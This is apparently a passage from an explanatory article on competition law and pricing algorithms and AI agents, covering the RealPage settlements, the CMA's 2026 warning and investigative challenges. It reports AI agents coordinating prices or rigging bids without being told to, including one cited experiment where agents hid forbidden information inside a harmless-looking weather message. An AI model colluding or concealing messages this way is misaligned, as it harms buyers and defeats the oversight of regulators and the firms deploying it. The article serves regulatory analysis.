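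In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge may not use another company's pricing software if the algorithm was trained on other landlords' data. On its face, this rules out software that RealPage could still lawfully offer, since RealPage may train its models on old data from many landlords.

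Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

### Why similar prices don't prove a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. British and EU law prohibit both anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never settle on definite terms. If a seller emails next month's prices to its rivals and they take those prices into account, that can be a concerted practice even if nobody replies.

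Under either approach, an authority usually has to show some contact or common understanding between the firms. Similar prices can have innocent causes, such as a shared rise in costs, and a shop that matches a rival's discount is competing. Even in tacit collusion, each firm may only have made sensible decisions using public information, and a court could not realistically order managers to ignore their rivals' prices.

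Choi Seung-jae, a law professor at Sejong University, told the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that authorities must prove an agreement before they can punish anyone, because similar prices alone don't amount to collusion. They therefore look for other evidence, such as messages, exchanges of private data, or a price rise that would have lost a firm money unless its rivals followed.

| Situation | What might show an agreement or concerted practice | Likely legal position |
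|---|---|---|
| Competitors use one pricing tool | Private data passing through the tool, or a common understanding that it aligns prices | Can be illegal, but using the same tool is not enough |
| Agents message each other | The messages | Probably illegal if they fix prices or rig bids, though untested in court |
| Agents only watch prices | Usually nothing | Generally legal, even if buyers pay more |

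### Competitors that use the same tool

Cases are easiest when people agree first and software carries out their plan. Baer (2023), a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told the US Senate about two companies that sold posters on Amazon. They met and agreed to stop competing on price, and the Department prosecuted them successfully.

Baer distinguished this from "hub-and-spoke" agreements, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a third party (the hub), such as a software supplier. These agreements are harder to prove because the competitors may never speak to each other. In its case against Willow Bridge, the Justice Department relied on the licence, the shared data and the claim that landlords understood the software's likely effect on prices.

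Such a case is much weaker without shared private data. In *Gibson*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another, and the hotels were free to reject its recommendations. The law firm Steptoe concludes from *Gibson* and RealPage that using the same AI tool won't always create liability, even when the users behave alike.

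Some tools fall between these two cases. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, considers a supplier that collects competitors' data and sends them a summary but never checks what they charge. American courts would treat this as an exchange of information, which is usually not illegal in itself but can be evidence of an agreement. Denmark's competition authority has formally warned the provider of an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. According to the law firm Bristows, the assistant had suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average. Such advice could push prices up without any contact between the carpenters.

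### The CMA's warning and the rules in force

On 4 March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a warning about algorithms and agents. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which software can lead to collusion:

- Firms agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. This is plainly illegal.
- Firms exchange sensitive information through a common algorithm or data hub, which can also be illegal.
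- Each firm uses a predictable program that follows price leaders and punishes price cuts. The cartel ban applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.
- An advanced AI system with a goal of maximum profit learns to coordinate, although no person intended it to.

The CMA wrote that agents could in theory learn to coordinate without being told to, but that their current use might be modest and researchers had not reached a consensus. It also cited an experiment in which agents that had been told not to share information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

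The CMA can open a market investigation when firms coordinate without a provable agreement. Unlike a cartel case, a market investigation allows the CMA to change how a market works without first showing that the firms reached an understanding or deciding whether anyone broke the law. The CMA could, for instance, consider limiting how quickly sellers see each other's prices.

The CMA advised firms to audit their pricing data, test how the wording of prompts affects prices, and consider explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions worked in some experiments and failed in others, so a firm would need to test its own. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that regulators may check code and data flows but overlook the prompt.

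UK firms can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover for breaking competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The CMA has announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared such information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

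California's law on pricing algorithms, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises it for targeting only explicit collusion through shared pricing tools. On that reading, it would not cover two sellers whose separate agents watched a public price list. Hovenkamp also describes how a new state statute is being used against software that takes data from competing petrol stations, recommends prices and can change them at the pump.

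The EU applies its general ban on anti-competitive agreements and concerted practices to algorithms. The European Commission has indicated that several investigations into algorithmic pricing are under way, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*.

### Whether a firm answers for its agent

The messages between Jules and Omar in the vehicle market would be strong evidence of bid-rigging if employees had written them. Because agents wrote them, the principals may never have read them, and a firm might then argue that it had agreed to nothing.

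Regulators largely reject that defence. The lawyers Prompers, Ford and colleagues point to the European Commission's guidelines, under which firms can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set their prices. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly says businesses are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law, though it covers consumer law, not cartels. The rule makes sense because the firm chooses the agent, sets its goal and keeps the extra profit. If the firm could blame its software, it would have little reason to stop the software from colluding.

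But holding firms responsible for their agents doesn't determine what counts as collusion. If two agents only watched public prices, the rule treats their firms as if they had watched the prices themselves, which is generally legal. The rule therefore covers Jules and Omar's pact but not the matching prices on Anthropic's listings board.

Legal scholars disagree about this gap. Schwartz (2026) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that even simple programs that copy competitors' prices can collude by accident, and that antitrust law doesn't reach them. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that antitrust law does reach tacit collusion by algorithms, because the reasons for tolerating it between people don't apply to software. The RealPage settlement gives this view some practical support, because it required RealPage to remove certain rents from its software's inputs,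 while a judge can't make a manager forget a rival's rent.

A broad rule could also do harm. Schwartz notes concerns that the Federal Trade Commission's cases against pricing algorithms would deter useful business conduct. A ban on reacting to rivals' prices, for example, would stop a small shop's software from matching a supermarket's discounts, which saves its customers money. Fines seem unsuitable for firms whose agents only watched prices, since a firm may not be able to tell which reactions are forbidden. Changes to the market's rules, such as those the CMA can impose after an investigation, would reduce the harm from coordinated pricing without anyone having to decide which firm was to blame.

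### Bargains without a public price

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce if investigators can't see the prices. A PYMNTS article argues that private bargaining between agents poses a different problem from collusion by sellers' pricing software, which leaves public prices that authorities can examine. When agents haggle over the last seat on a flight, for example, they may reach a cartel-like price through messages that nobody keeps or that people can't interpret. Assad and colleagues could look for sudden changes in German petrol stations' pricing because those prices were visible. If each passenger's agent negotiates a different fare, investigators may have no comparable series of prices to study.

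Hauser, in *AI Risks Hindering DOJ Antitrust Cases With Complex Pricing Data*, adds that software can quickly detect a cartel member that undercuts the others, so members have less need to meet. Investigators therefore lose some of the contacts they would normally use to prove an agreement.

A competition authority could still look for signs of collusion in private bargaining by collecting the offers that many buyers' agents received and checking whether different sellers' offers move together. The CMA already uses AI to look for bid-rigging in public procurement, where the buyer holds all the bids. But agents would have to keep their messages for long enough, and buyers' records would not include messages between sellers' agents. An audit trail could preserve those only if the sellers' systems recorded them.

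Investigators would also need to know whose agent made each offer. Idowu and colleagues warn that this is difficult if firms can easily copy or modify their agents. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents or their actions to the legal identity of a person or company. For a cartel investigation, the record of those links should also show which model and instructions each firm was using, and when it changed them. If two sellers raised their prices on the day both switched to the same supplier's agent, investigators would have a lead.

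Willow Bridge's settlement already includes a similar requirement. The company must give the Justice Department documents on how its pricing software is trained, how the software sets prices and what has changed, and let the Department inspect the code. Extending this to every firm would expose many trade secrets. Lee Jung-hee, an economist at Chung-Ang University, suggested in Kyunghyang Shinmun that investigators should have this access only to the algorithms of firms under suspicion. For agents built on language models, investigators would also need the prompts and the exact model version, because the surrounding code may reveal very little about why an agent refused to lower its price.
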